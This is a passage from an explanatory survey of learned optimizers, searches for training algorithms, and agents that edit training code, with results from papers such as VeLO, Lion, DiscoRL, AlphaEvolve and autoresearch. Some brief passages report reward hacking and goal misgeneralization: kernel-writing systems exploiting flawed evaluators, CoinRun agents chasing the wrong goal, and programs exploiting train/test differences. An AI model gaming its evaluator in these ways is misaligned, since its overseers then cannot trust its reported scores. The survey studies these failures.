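Neither experiment tested whether improvement accelerates. Such a test would need a series of editors, each produced by the last and given the same starting agent and budget. Acceleration would appear as gains that grow from one editor to the next. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They report that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and suspect that the fixed tasks and evaluation were the cause. University of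 Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a similar stall in a long search, where a fixed evaluator could no longer distinguish between strong candidates. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* finds that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that none has shown reliable acceleration.

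## Experiments on neural networks trained to act as optimizers

Hyperagents and AIDE² rewrite prompts and programs around language models whose weights never change. A learned optimizer, here meaning a trained update rule, outputs only changes to a network's weights, so it cannot edit its evaluator. Any gap between its score and the intended aim must come from its designers' choice of score and training tasks.

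### How a learned optimizer works

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures its error. After each small batch of data, the training program computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Adam, the usual hand-designed optimizer, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the gradient's typical size. A learned optimizer's network takes similar quantities as inputs.

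*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a recent learned optimizer. For each weight, its inputs include the weight's value, its gradient, a running average of the squared gradient and three running averages of the gradient itself. Each gradient average *m* follows *m* ← β*m* + (1 − β)*g*, where *g* is the latest gradient. The three averages use β = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, so they cover roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. The inputs pass through two layers of eight units, which produce one number, the proposed change to the weight. The optimizer applies the same network to every weight, so it can train a model of any size.

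The rule has weights of its own, φ, and researchers train these in an outer loop. The inner loop uses the rule to train an ordinary network for *T* steps, the unroll. A common meta-objective is the average loss along the way,

*J*(φ) = (1/*T*) Σ *L*(*w*ₜ)

where *w*ₜ are the ordinary network's weights at step *t*. The outer loop adjusts φ to lower *J* over many tasks. Some researchers use only the loss at the end of the unroll.

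Calculating how *J* depends on φ through thousands of steps gives very noisy results, so recent work mostly uses evolution strategies. The outer loop nudges φ at random, trains a network with each nudged copy, and moves φ towards the nudges that gave lower losses. If two copies with opposite nudges +ε and −ε reach average losses of 2.1 and 2.3, φ shifts slightly in the direction of +ε. Celo2's training updates φ after every 50 inner steps instead of waiting for the unroll to end. It carries the partly trained network and the accumulated nudges forward, which keeps the estimates unbiased for the whole unroll. The procedure doesn't account for steps after the unroll ends.

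### A rule that failed on a different activation function

The modern line of work began with *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016). Its update rule was a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, and it learned to train a small network to recognize handwritten digits. The goal was a low loss at the end of training. A meta-objective that counted only the final loss would have provided a training signal only at the last step, so the researchers added up the loss at every step instead. The runs lasted 100 steps, and the rule learned from stretches of 20.

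The rule beat Adam and three other hand-made optimizers on new runs, each with a tuned step size, and it stayed ahead when the runs continued to 200 steps. It also worked on networks with twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer. Then Andrychowicz and colleagues changed the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. They had trained the rule on networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs. The rule did not train the network well with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The tests on larger networks did not reveal this failure because those networks all used sigmoid units.

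### Why a short unroll favours small steps

Training a large network takes many thousands of steps, and the outer loop has to repeat the inner loop thousands of times, so designers judge a rule over far fewer steps than they intend to use it for. Wu, Ren and colleagues showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) that these short evaluations favour rules that take steps far too small for long training.

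A loss with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let the loss be ½(*x*² + 0.01*y*²), starting from *x* = 0 and *y* = 10, where it equals 0.5. All of that loss comes from *y*, which has a long way to go down a shallow slope. The weight *x* is already perfect, but each measurement of its gradient contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With step size α, one step takes *y* from 10 to 10(1 − 0.01α) and knocks *x* off its ideal value by about α. The expected loss after one step is

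½[α² + (1 − 0.01α)²]

which is lowest when α is about 0.01. The table compares that step size with 0.5, and with a schedule that holds 0.5 for 900 steps and then shrinks it, using 1/(3 + *k*) at the *k*-th of the last 100 steps.

| Steps taken | Loss with 0.01 | Loss with 0.5 | Loss with 0.5, then decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
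| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

The larger step size does worse for about the first 40 steps, so optimizing a meta-objective with a 20-step unroll would rule it out. Choosing the step size at each step to make the next step as good as possible hardly helps. The step size then rises to about 0.02, and the loss after 1,000 steps is still 0.36. A good schedule leaves the noise in *x* while *y* moves to its optimum, and removes the noise at the end.

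Wu and colleagues studied a version with 1,000 weights and 250 steps, in which they could set both the step size and the momentum (how much of the previous change carries over into the next). A schedule chosen step by step to minimize the next step's loss ended with a loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best constant settings and 4.25 for a schedule fitted to the loss at step 250. The bias requires both noisy gradients and slopes that differ greatly between directions, and most neural network training has both. When they removed the noise, the step-by-step schedule matched the fitted one.

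They found the same effect in a digit-recognition network. They tuned the starting step size and its decay rate to minimize the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps, then ran each schedule for 20,000 steps. The schedule tuned for 100 steps left a training loss more than 1,000 times as high as the one tuned for 20,000. The difference in the share of digits misread was smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

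A rule that takes tiny steps is doing what the meta-objective rewards, so this mismatch between proxy and aim does not depend on luck or on an exploit. More thorough optimization makes it worse. Wu and colleagues noticed in early trials that a poor outer loop could get stuck at settings that happened to work well, and they warn that a better outer loop would produce worse training. Running the rule for longer would reveal the problem, as with the longer re-runs that Moser and colleagues recommend for self-modifying agents, but repeating the evaluation on fresh data would not.

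Using one fixed batch of data whenever designers look ahead, which might remove the bias if noise causes it, also failed. When Wu and colleagues tried this with a method that adapts the step size during training, the step sizes became so large that training was unstable.

### What the trained rules contain

A learned optimizer is a set of weights, so nobody can simply read it the way they can read Lion, a few lines of code found by a search program. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained recurrent optimizers on four small problems and examined how their internal states changed. The optimizers received only the gradient as input, so they had to learn anything else they needed.

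They mostly rediscovered methods that engineers already use. All four had learned a form of gradient clipping, which stops a very large gradient from causing a very large change. They also had momentum. Near the point where a rule's internal state settles, its behaviour is almost linear, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues could rewrite it as a set of familiar momentum equations,

*v* ← β*v* + α*g*

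each with its own β and α. In some rules, the β they recovered exactly matched the best value found by tuning ordinary momentum by hand, and those rules performed no better than ordinary momentum.

The rules also lowered their step size when gradients were large, as Adam does, but by a mechanism new to the researchers. The rule trained on digit recognition used different step sizes for different layers of the network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since the rule may have responded to some other feature that varies between layers.

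Two rules also learned a step-size schedule. Even with the gradient held at zero, their internal state followed a fixed path that changed the step size over time. This schedule may not suit longer runs, because the rules learned it from unrolls of limited length. On the regression problems, ordinary momentum kept reducing the loss late in training, but the learned rule scored better because the meta-objective, average loss, gives most weight to the early steps, when losses are large.

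These mechanisms look like good engineering for the problems and run length that the designers trained a rule on, and none of them suggests that the rule has a goal of its own.

### Thousands of tasks and a disputed result

After the failure with ReLU, a natural response was to train on more kinds of network. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) used about 6,000 tasks in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, starting with unrolls of 240 to 360 steps. Performance on unseen tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew. On average, the learned rule did slightly better than Adam with a step size tuned for each task over 14 trials, though hand-made optimizers did better on many individual tasks. To limit compute, the researchers used only training tasks that took less than a tenth of a second per step. They wanted a rule for large modern networks but trained it on small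 substitutes, so the tasks were a second proxy alongside the short unrolls.

Metz and colleagues computed their meta-objective on data that the inner network had not trained on, so it rewarded changes that help a network generalize. They tested the resulting rule on the loss ½(*x* − *y*)², which is zero wherever *x* equals *y*. Adam goes to the nearest such point, but the learned rule also moved both weights, *x* and *y*, towards zero, as if the loss included a penalty for large weights. The rule acquired this preference, which nobody had written into it, from training tasks on which smaller weights tended to generalize better. This preference could do harm on a problem that needs large weights.

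The same paper reports that the rule could train new learned optimizers from scratch, which Metz and colleagues compare to the first time a compiler can compile itself. This result shows that the rule works on a task very different from those it was trained on. It is not evidence of recursive self-improvement, which would require the second generation of optimizers to be better than the first at training a third.

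The largest attempt so far is the optimizer in *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), trained with about 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips. To address short-horizon bias, its training used unrolls of up to 200,000 steps and a meta-objective based on the final loss. *VeLO* describes the optimizer as having no settings to tune and as training models dramatically faster than Adam with a tuned step size. On more than 14 per cent of its test tasks, the speed-up was over sixteenfold.

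In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested VeLO on four larger tasks from an industry benchmark: predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), classifying photographs (ImageNet) and predicting properties of molecules (OGBG). They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings. The table gives the training loss after the same number of steps for VeLO, Adam and NAdamW, a close relative of Adam.

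| Job | Adam | NAdamW | VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1225 | 0.1220 | 0.1229 |
| FastMRI | 0.2702 | 0.2750 | 0.2804 |
| ImageNet | 0.0470 | 0.0470 | 0.1046 |
| OGBG | 0.0165 | 0.0197 | 0.0153 |

Untuned Adam reached a lower loss than VeLO on three of the four jobs, although the difference on Criteo is too small to matter. On ImageNet, VeLO had more than twice Adam's training loss but the lowest loss of all six optimizers on new photographs. Training loss is a proxy for performance on new data, so the loss on new photographs is a measure closer to the aim.

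Rezk and colleagues also dispute that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user must specify the number of training steps in advance. They set it to either the number of steps that fit into the full time limit or 75 per cent of that number. With the lower number, VeLO reached the target training loss on Criteo in time but missed it on OGBG, where it optimized too greedily and settled at a poor solution. With the higher number, it reached the target on OGBG but not on Criteo. The user therefore still has to balance early progress against late progress for each job when choosing the number of steps.

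The original speed claims and the retest can both be right, because most of the evidence for the speed-ups came from a suite of tasks resembling those VeLO had trained on, and the industry benchmark differs more from those training tasks. But an optimizer that is fast only on familiar tasks saves too little compute to make up for the large amount used to train it. Moudgil and colleagues report that VeLO also fails on models with more than 600 million parameters.

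### Rules that run far beyond their training

Training Celo2 took only 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, using four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images and unrolls of 100 to 2,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues then used it to train an image model for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest unroll. It remained stable throughout and reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. They also used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of the networks in its training tasks. On that model, it outperformed both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW, the standard variant of Adam.

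This success fits Wu and colleagues' analysis, because Celo2 does not learn the step size, which short unrolls distort. A fixed formula rescales the learned network's output, so the network influences the direction of each change to a block of weights but not the overall size of that change. A person chooses the step size by trial and uses a standard schedule that raises it briefly and then decays it. An earlier version, Celo, also learned its schedule and did not generalize to large models.

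Much of the rest of Celo2 is also hand-made. It uses Adam to update some weights, and it borrows orthogonalization from Muon, a recent hand-made optimizer. Orthogonalization rebalances the changes to a whole matrix of weights so that a few directions don't dominate. Moudgil and colleagues ran one variant that differed from Muon only in the input to this step, which was a learned change instead of ordinary momentum. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the final loss was 3.3559 for the variant and 3.3564 for Muon. The learned part therefore made almost no difference to the final loss, although the variant was ahead for most of the run.

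Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, tried to correct the training instead. Every unroll normally starts with an untrained network, so the rule is trained constantly on the early steps and rarely on the late ones. Under Celo2's method of sampling unroll lengths, half of all unrolls are shorter than about 450 steps, and only one in ten exceeds 1,500. Huang and colleagues' method, ELO, saves the state of the inner network at its lowest loss and starts 80 per cent of later unrolls from a saved state.

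By itself, this change made training unstable, because it exposed the rule to difficult late stages before the rule had learned much. ELO therefore first trains the rule to imitate a hand-designed optimizer, then gradually shifts the meta-objective from imitation to the loss. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs for two kinds of image model, each trained for 50,000 steps.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
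|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple learned rule | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple learned rule with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO made the simple rule, which has no borrowed orthogonalization, work and helped Celo2 slightly. Longer practice was only part of the cause, since imitation alone substantially improved the simple rule in a language-model test. The saved states added a further gain that grew late in training. The learned rules also needed stronger image augmentation than AdamW to avoid overfitting, which a meta-objective that counts only training loss would be expected to cause.

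Celo2 with ELO beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. These tests were not fully held out, because Huang and colleagues had used the smaller model to choose which optimizer to imitate and the larger one to choose how often to resume from a saved state. On the model with 1.3 billion parameters, which had not guided those choices, Muon had the lowest loss. This reversal may be due to scale rather than to those choices, since Huang and colleagues observe that their rules adapt less well to different model sizes than strong hand-made optimizers do.

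The longest extrapolation is in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026). Its optimizer stores averages of past gradients from separate time spans and learns how to weight them. The optimizer was trained on 160-step runs of four networks, each with fewer than 10,000 parameters. It was then used to train a small language model, BERT-Tiny, for 100,000 steps, which is 625 times as long. The final loss was 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam. On GPT-Tiny, the loss after 50,000 steps was 4.250, compared with 4.268 for Adam.

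In both results, Adam still updated the weights that turn words into numbers and back. When the learned rule updated everything, Adam did better on both models, 3.815 to 3.889 and 4.268 to 4.299. Adam also ran at its default settings, with no schedule or tuning. The gain on BERT-Tiny depended on giving the rule a much longer memory than it had in training. With its original 63-step memory, the rule scored 3.824, slightly worse than Adam. The experiment shows that a rule can remain stable far beyond its unroll, but not that it beats a tuned hand-made optimizer.

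Learned rules also take more time and memory to run. On GPT-Tiny, each step with Choi and colleagues' rule took 2.3 times as long as with Adam, so its small advantage over the same number of steps would probably disappear if both ran for the same amount of time. Celo2 stores more numbers per weight than Adam, and orthogonalization makes it about 1.3 times as slow. For large language models, a tuned hand-made optimizer remains the safer choice, and the best learned rules come close to its performance partly by incorporating its components.

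### Trained models that search internally

With mesa-optimizers, the other kind of learned optimizer, researchers have to infer the objective from behaviour or from the network's internal activity.

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels made this failure much less common.

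The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. In short-horizon bias, by contrast, the score itself favours the wrong rule. As with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, training could not distinguish between two possible goals, in this case reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. Testing on held-out levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed the problem either. The behaviour does not establish that the agent had a goal of reaching the end, because a habit of moving right and dodging whatever appears would produce the same runs without any search.

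In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internal signals of a related agent. It had learned to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels (sets of internal signals laid out like a map) that tracked the cheese's position. By changing those signals, they could partly steer the agent towards a chosen square. The network represented one of its targets in a form that affected its behaviour, but it appeared to pursue several targets depending on the situation. The study did not show that the agent searched among possible routes.

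Evidence of planning comes from other games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push may make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planning procedure. Simple classifiers called probes, trained on the agent's internal activity, could predict the direction from which the agent would later step onto a square and the direction in which it would push a box. These plans improved when the agent had extra computing steps before its first move, and editing them changed the route it took. The researchers conclude that the agent internally forms, evaluates and revises plans.

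In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found a more limited ability in the network of the chess program Leela, which they examined without the program's usual search procedure. In positions where the network found the single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Looking ahead along one good line is weaker than comparing many alternatives, and the researchers had selected positions where looking ahead helps.

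These studies found that some trained networks plan internally, which had been only a theoretical possibility. They provide much less evidence about wrong inner goals. The Sokoban and chess networks planned towards outcomes that their training rewarded, and unlike the CoinRun experiment, neither study set up a conflict between two possible goals. The CoinRun results, however, do not show whether the agent planned. Researchers could combine the two methods by training a Sokoban agent on levels where the marked squares always lie along one wall. They could then move the squares and use the probes to check whether the agent still planned to push its boxes towards the wall.

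## Searches for new training algorithms and agents that edit training code

Researchers can search over programs instead of training a network to act as the update rule. The result is code that a person can read, shorten and test line by line.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from an empty program

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for complete learning algorithms. Each program has three functions. Setup fills a small memory with starting values, Predict computes an answer for one example, and Learn changes the memory after seeing the correct answer. The functions can use 65 operations that students typically learn by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The list contains no derivatives or machine-learning concepts.

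The search begins with a population of empty programs. It repeatedly draws a few at random, copies the best, randomly changes the copy and discards the oldest program. Good programs are rare. On data made for linear regression, only about one random program in 10 million did better than the standard method, even after the researchers had narrowed the choice of operations.

The researchers used proxy tasks that took little compute, so they could test thousands of programs a second. Each program had to tell apart two kinds of object in small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. A random projection first shrank each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The dataset's ten kinds of object make 45 pairs. The researchers used 36 pairs for the search and the other nine to choose among the finished programs.

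The number of tasks used in the search determined whether the resulting program learned anything. In one experiment, a small neural network with fixed weights generated the correct answers. A search on a single task produced a program with that network's weights written in as constants. A search on 100 tasks, each needing different weights, produced backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each weight affects the error. The single-task program resembles the bug-repair agent with stored answers, and adding tasks was enough to remove the advantage of storing them.

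On full-size CIFAR-10 images, the best evolved algorithm classified 84.1 per cent correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network, averaged over five random seeds. It also beat that network on three other image datasets, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. But the evolved programs needed repairs before they could transfer to new tasks. Some computed a setting such as the learning rate from an unrelated quantity that happened to be the right size on the search tasks. Real and colleagues found these lines by hand and replaced them with constants that could be tuned for the new task.

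Many of the program's features were known techniques, including normalized gradients and weight averaging. In an unusual form of averaging, the program switched to the sum of all its past weights after each prediction, and Learn switched back before the next training step. The evaluator never calls Learn during the test, so the program used the summed weights there. This is a legitimate way to improve accuracy, but it depends on a difference between training and testing that a program could also use to game a test.

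The search adapted to its conditions. When the tasks allowed only a few passes through the data, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with three of 30 when training was longer. With ten kinds of object instead of two, 24 of 30 runs derived the learning rate from the average of the weights. Real and colleagues do not know why this helped.

### Lion and the overfitting of proxy tasks

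The search that produced the Lion optimizer was narrower, because it changed only the optimizer and started from AdamW. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) let programs combine 45 mathematical functions in any number of steps. Starting from a good program mattered because the best of more than two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW.

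Each proxy task took less than 20 minutes on one TPU chip, while the intended uses could need more than 10,000 times as much computing. The researchers also tested how well the programs carried over to a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. Scores on both tasks rose at first, but later the proxy score kept rising while the score on the larger task fell, which Chen and colleagues call meta-overfitting. In one run the fall began after about 15 per cent of the search, and in another after about 90 per cent. Half of 50 runs began to meta-overfit early, and runs that did so later tended to find programs that worked better on the larger task.

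This is a direct measurement of a widening gap between the proxy and the aim, in a system that has no language model and cannot change its evaluator. It also means that a longer search can produce a worse optimizer.

Chen and colleagues filtered the candidates in stages. A program that did well on the proxy went on to a task ten times larger, and only programs that beat the baseline there went on to one 100 times larger. The researchers then simplified the survivor, in the expectation that simpler programs generalize better. They removed an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a step that clipped the gradient, none of which had any useful effect. What remained was Lion:

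*u* = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)

*w* ← *w* − α(*u* + λ*w*)

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Here *g* is the gradient, *m* is a running average of past gradients, α is the step size, and λ is how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero. The sign function returns +1 or −1, so apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient.

Hand-designed optimizers had already used the sign. Lion's new feature is the use of two weights for the latest gradient, 10 per cent when it computes the update direction and 1 per cent when it updates its memory. A small image model reached 79.5 per cent accuracy with both weights, 78.2 per cent with a single weight for both steps, and 78.9 per cent with AdamW.

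| Test | AdamW or Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| ViT-B/16 with stronger image augmentation | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| Language model with 7.5 billion parameters, average of 21 language-understanding tasks | 61.3% | 61.7% |

The gains held at a far larger scale than the search had used, though not in every experiment. In one case Lion reached a given accuracy with a fifth of the pretraining compute. In the largest language-model experiments, it made no difference to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lion was slightly ahead on the task averages, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably more reliable. They also expect Lion to have no advantage over AdamW when each training step uses fewer than 64 examples.

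Comparisons between optimizers depend heavily on tuning. Wen and Hall (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, retested ten optimizers for language models and found that many claimed speedups came from poorly tuned baselines. The fastest, which were a different type from Lion, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. In *OLion* (2026), a newer optimizer beat AdamW, Muon and Lion on a model with 7 billion parameters, but the baselines ran at their default settings and so may also have been poorly tuned.

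### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from the rewards it receives. Testing a new reinforcement learning rule is slow because each test needs many simulated games. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that Lion's search needed 30,000 evaluations per seed, and excludes such searches from its experiments. DeepMind's researchers instead represented the rule as a neural network and trained it by following gradients through the agents' learning.

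*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which the training rule determines what agents should predict. Most hand-designed methods have agents estimate a value function, the reward they can expect from each situation. In this system, an agent outputs its action probabilities and 30 other numbers with no assigned meaning. The rule processes a stretch of the agent's experience backwards and outputs targets for both. Its inputs don't include the screen or the list of possible actions, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments.

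The researchers trained the rule on toy problems. In some, an agent collected objects on a small grid, and in others, the first of a long series of choices determined the reward at the end. The learned rule beat A2C, a standard hand-designed method, on most of these problems. The 30 numbers came to encode something close to a value function, although the meta-objective did not require one.

Agents trained with the rule then exceeded human scores on 14 Atari games, which are far more complex than anything in the rule's training. They exceeded human scores on more games as the researchers added training environments, and environments with delayed rewards helped most. The rule still did worse than A2C overall, and on one game it settled too early on a poor strategy.

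A 2025 *Nature* paper by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues scaled up the idea with a system called DiscoRL. They trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of games not used in its training, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat leading hand-designed methods on several benchmarks, and that performance rose with the number, variety and difficulty of the training environments. Disco103's training differed from Disco57's in all these respects, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of variety. The agents' predictions also captured information that a standard value function does not single out, such as upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's own choices would soon become.

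This breadth required a lot of compute and data. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, and Disco57 used about 34 billion steps of play. *GREMLIN* follows the same procedure with automatically generated environments and about 225 million steps, but its agents receive short lists of numbers instead of images, which makes each step much easier to learn from.

Researchers judge these rules by how much reward the resulting agents collect. This doesn't measure how an agent behaves when its training reward fit more than one goal. In CoinRun, one of the ProcGen games, agents ran past the coin when it was moved from its training position. A rule that raises CoinRun scores more quickly could also lead agents to learn this mistake sooner.

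### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains Gemini

Language models can propose much larger edits than random mutation can. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent in which Gemini models rewrite programs, automatic evaluators score the results, and a database supplies the better programs for later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplication in a kernel used to train Gemini. This made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

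These figures imply that the kernel took about 5.3 per cent of the training time, since making it 1.23 times as fast would then save 5.3 × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 1 per cent of the total. The loop does feed back into itself, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, but a 1 per cent saving is little evidence of whether the next Gemini will find more savings than this one. The question of scale does not arise as it did for Lion, because Google measured the gain on the system it wanted to speed up.

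A kernel of this kind also has a clear standard of correctness. It should return the same product as the old one, apart from rounding, so engineers can check its output and speed separately. Other kernel-writing systems have exploited flaws in their evaluators, which shows that a clear standard does not help if the evaluator checks it badly.

AlphaEvolve also edited a training procedure that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Over 15 rounds of mutation, it changed the optimizer, the starting weights and the loss function. Letting an agent rewrite the loss function is normally risky, because making the loss easier to minimize looks like progress, but here anyone can check the resulting algorithm with algebra. The algorithm multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method.

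Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports wider use of the agent a year later. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. The size of that gain probably reflects the starting code as much as the agent, since the heavily optimized Gemini kernel improved far less.

### Autoresearch and the five-minute experiment

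In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small loop in which a coding agent improves a program that trains a language model. The agent may edit one file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The data and the evaluation code stay fixed, and a person writes the instructions. Each version trains for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loop's success to using a single, unambiguous number as the score.

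That number is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text. It equals the loss per token divided by the product of ln 2 and the average number of bytes per token. A loss of 2.8 with four bytes per token gives 2.8/(0.693 × 4), or 1.01. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair if the agent changes how the text is split into tokens.

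The agent looks for better settings of the architecture, the optimizer and the other training parameters, according to Karpathy's announcement, quoted by Garry's List. Karpathy then reported a longer run on nanochat, his project for training small chat models. Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer model and found about 20 that lowered the loss. These included adding a missing scale factor to the attention calculation, improving the AdamW settings and changing the starting weights. All of them also helped on a 24-layer model, and together they cut the time needed to match the older model GPT-2 by 11 per cent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

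Luck alone would not explain this. The formula in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* implies that a loop that tried 700 useless changes would accept about six of them, and there would be no reason to expect those six to work on a deeper model. But doubling the depth is a small change compared with the 500-fold increase that exposed overfitting in the search for Lion.

Later studies applied the loop to other problems. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved all three of the training programs they started with. One had to keep the model under a size limit, another had to finish within a fixed time, and the third had to train faster without falling below a required accuracy. Limits like these stop an agent from raising its score by sacrificing something else the designers care about, as long as the designers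 anticipate that sacrifice.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave the same loop to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The task was to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited, using an error-prone transcript. The better agent's program was about ten times as good on held-out data as one that engineers had refined for months, and replaced it in a commercial product. This is strong evidence of a useful gain, although the agents were writing a text-matching algorithm, not training code.

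An agent's memory of its own experiments affects how much progress it makes. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, changed one part of the memory at a time, with three language models. Keeping a short digest of every attempt, which the agent could expand when needed, beat dropping the oldest attempts by 1.6 to 19.2 per cent in all six comparisons. A single rolling summary barely helped. Their combined system then wrote correct kernels that beat the standard version on 47 of 50 problems, but they had used some problems from the same set to choose its design.

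### When an agent makes training resemble the test

*Athanor* (2026) describes a less obvious kind of edit, made by an agent that was training a language model by reinforcement learning. The model picked each word partly at random when practising on problems, but always picked the most probable word during validation. The agent compared validation answers from before training and after 25 steps, and found that many were still being cut off for length. It rewrote the training code so that the model also picked the most probable words in a quarter of its practice answers, and left the validation settings unchanged.

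This edit serves the intended aim if users will run the model the way validation does, because the model now trains under realistic conditions. If they will run it with some randomness, part of the gain may disappear in use. The validation score would rise in both cases, but an engineer could tell them apart by scoring the old and new models under both settings.

In most of these loops, the model that proposes the edits stays the same. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) proposes a loop like Karpathy's, in which an agent edits a training script, but the reward also updates the agent's weights. Any behavior that raises the score would then become part of the model, and nobody could find it by reading the script.

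### SEAL and the cost of updating one's own weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. A training program then updates the model's weights on those notes, and the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop tries several sets of notes, keeps those that lead to better answers, and trains the model to write more like them.

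Accuracy was 33.5 per cent when the model trained on the passage alone and 47.0 per cent with SEAL. With notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, it was 46.3 per cent. In a second experiment, the model chose how to vary the examples in a visual puzzle and which training settings to use. Its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent, but the test used only eight held-out puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because they could be solved with good settings.

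As the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. The outer loop had scored each set of notes only on the passage it described, so the meta-objective did not reward keeping old knowledge. This omission resembles the bug-repair agent's missing rule about customers' files. Scoring each update on earlier passages as well would penalize forgetting, but evaluation would take longer.

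### Tuning, rediscovery and new mechanisms

| Kind of change | Examples | Results beyond the selection tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | AdamW settings and starting weights in autoresearch; training settings in SEAL | Autoresearch's changes worked on a model twice as deep |
| Known techniques | Backpropagation, noise and weight averaging in AutoML-Zero; value-like predictions in the 2020 reinforcement-learning rule | AutoML-Zero's algorithm beat a simple network on three other datasets, after manual repair |
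| New mechanisms | Lion's two averaging rates; DiscoRL's predictions; AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm | Lion helped many image models but not the largest language models' perplexity; algebra confirms the matrix algorithm |

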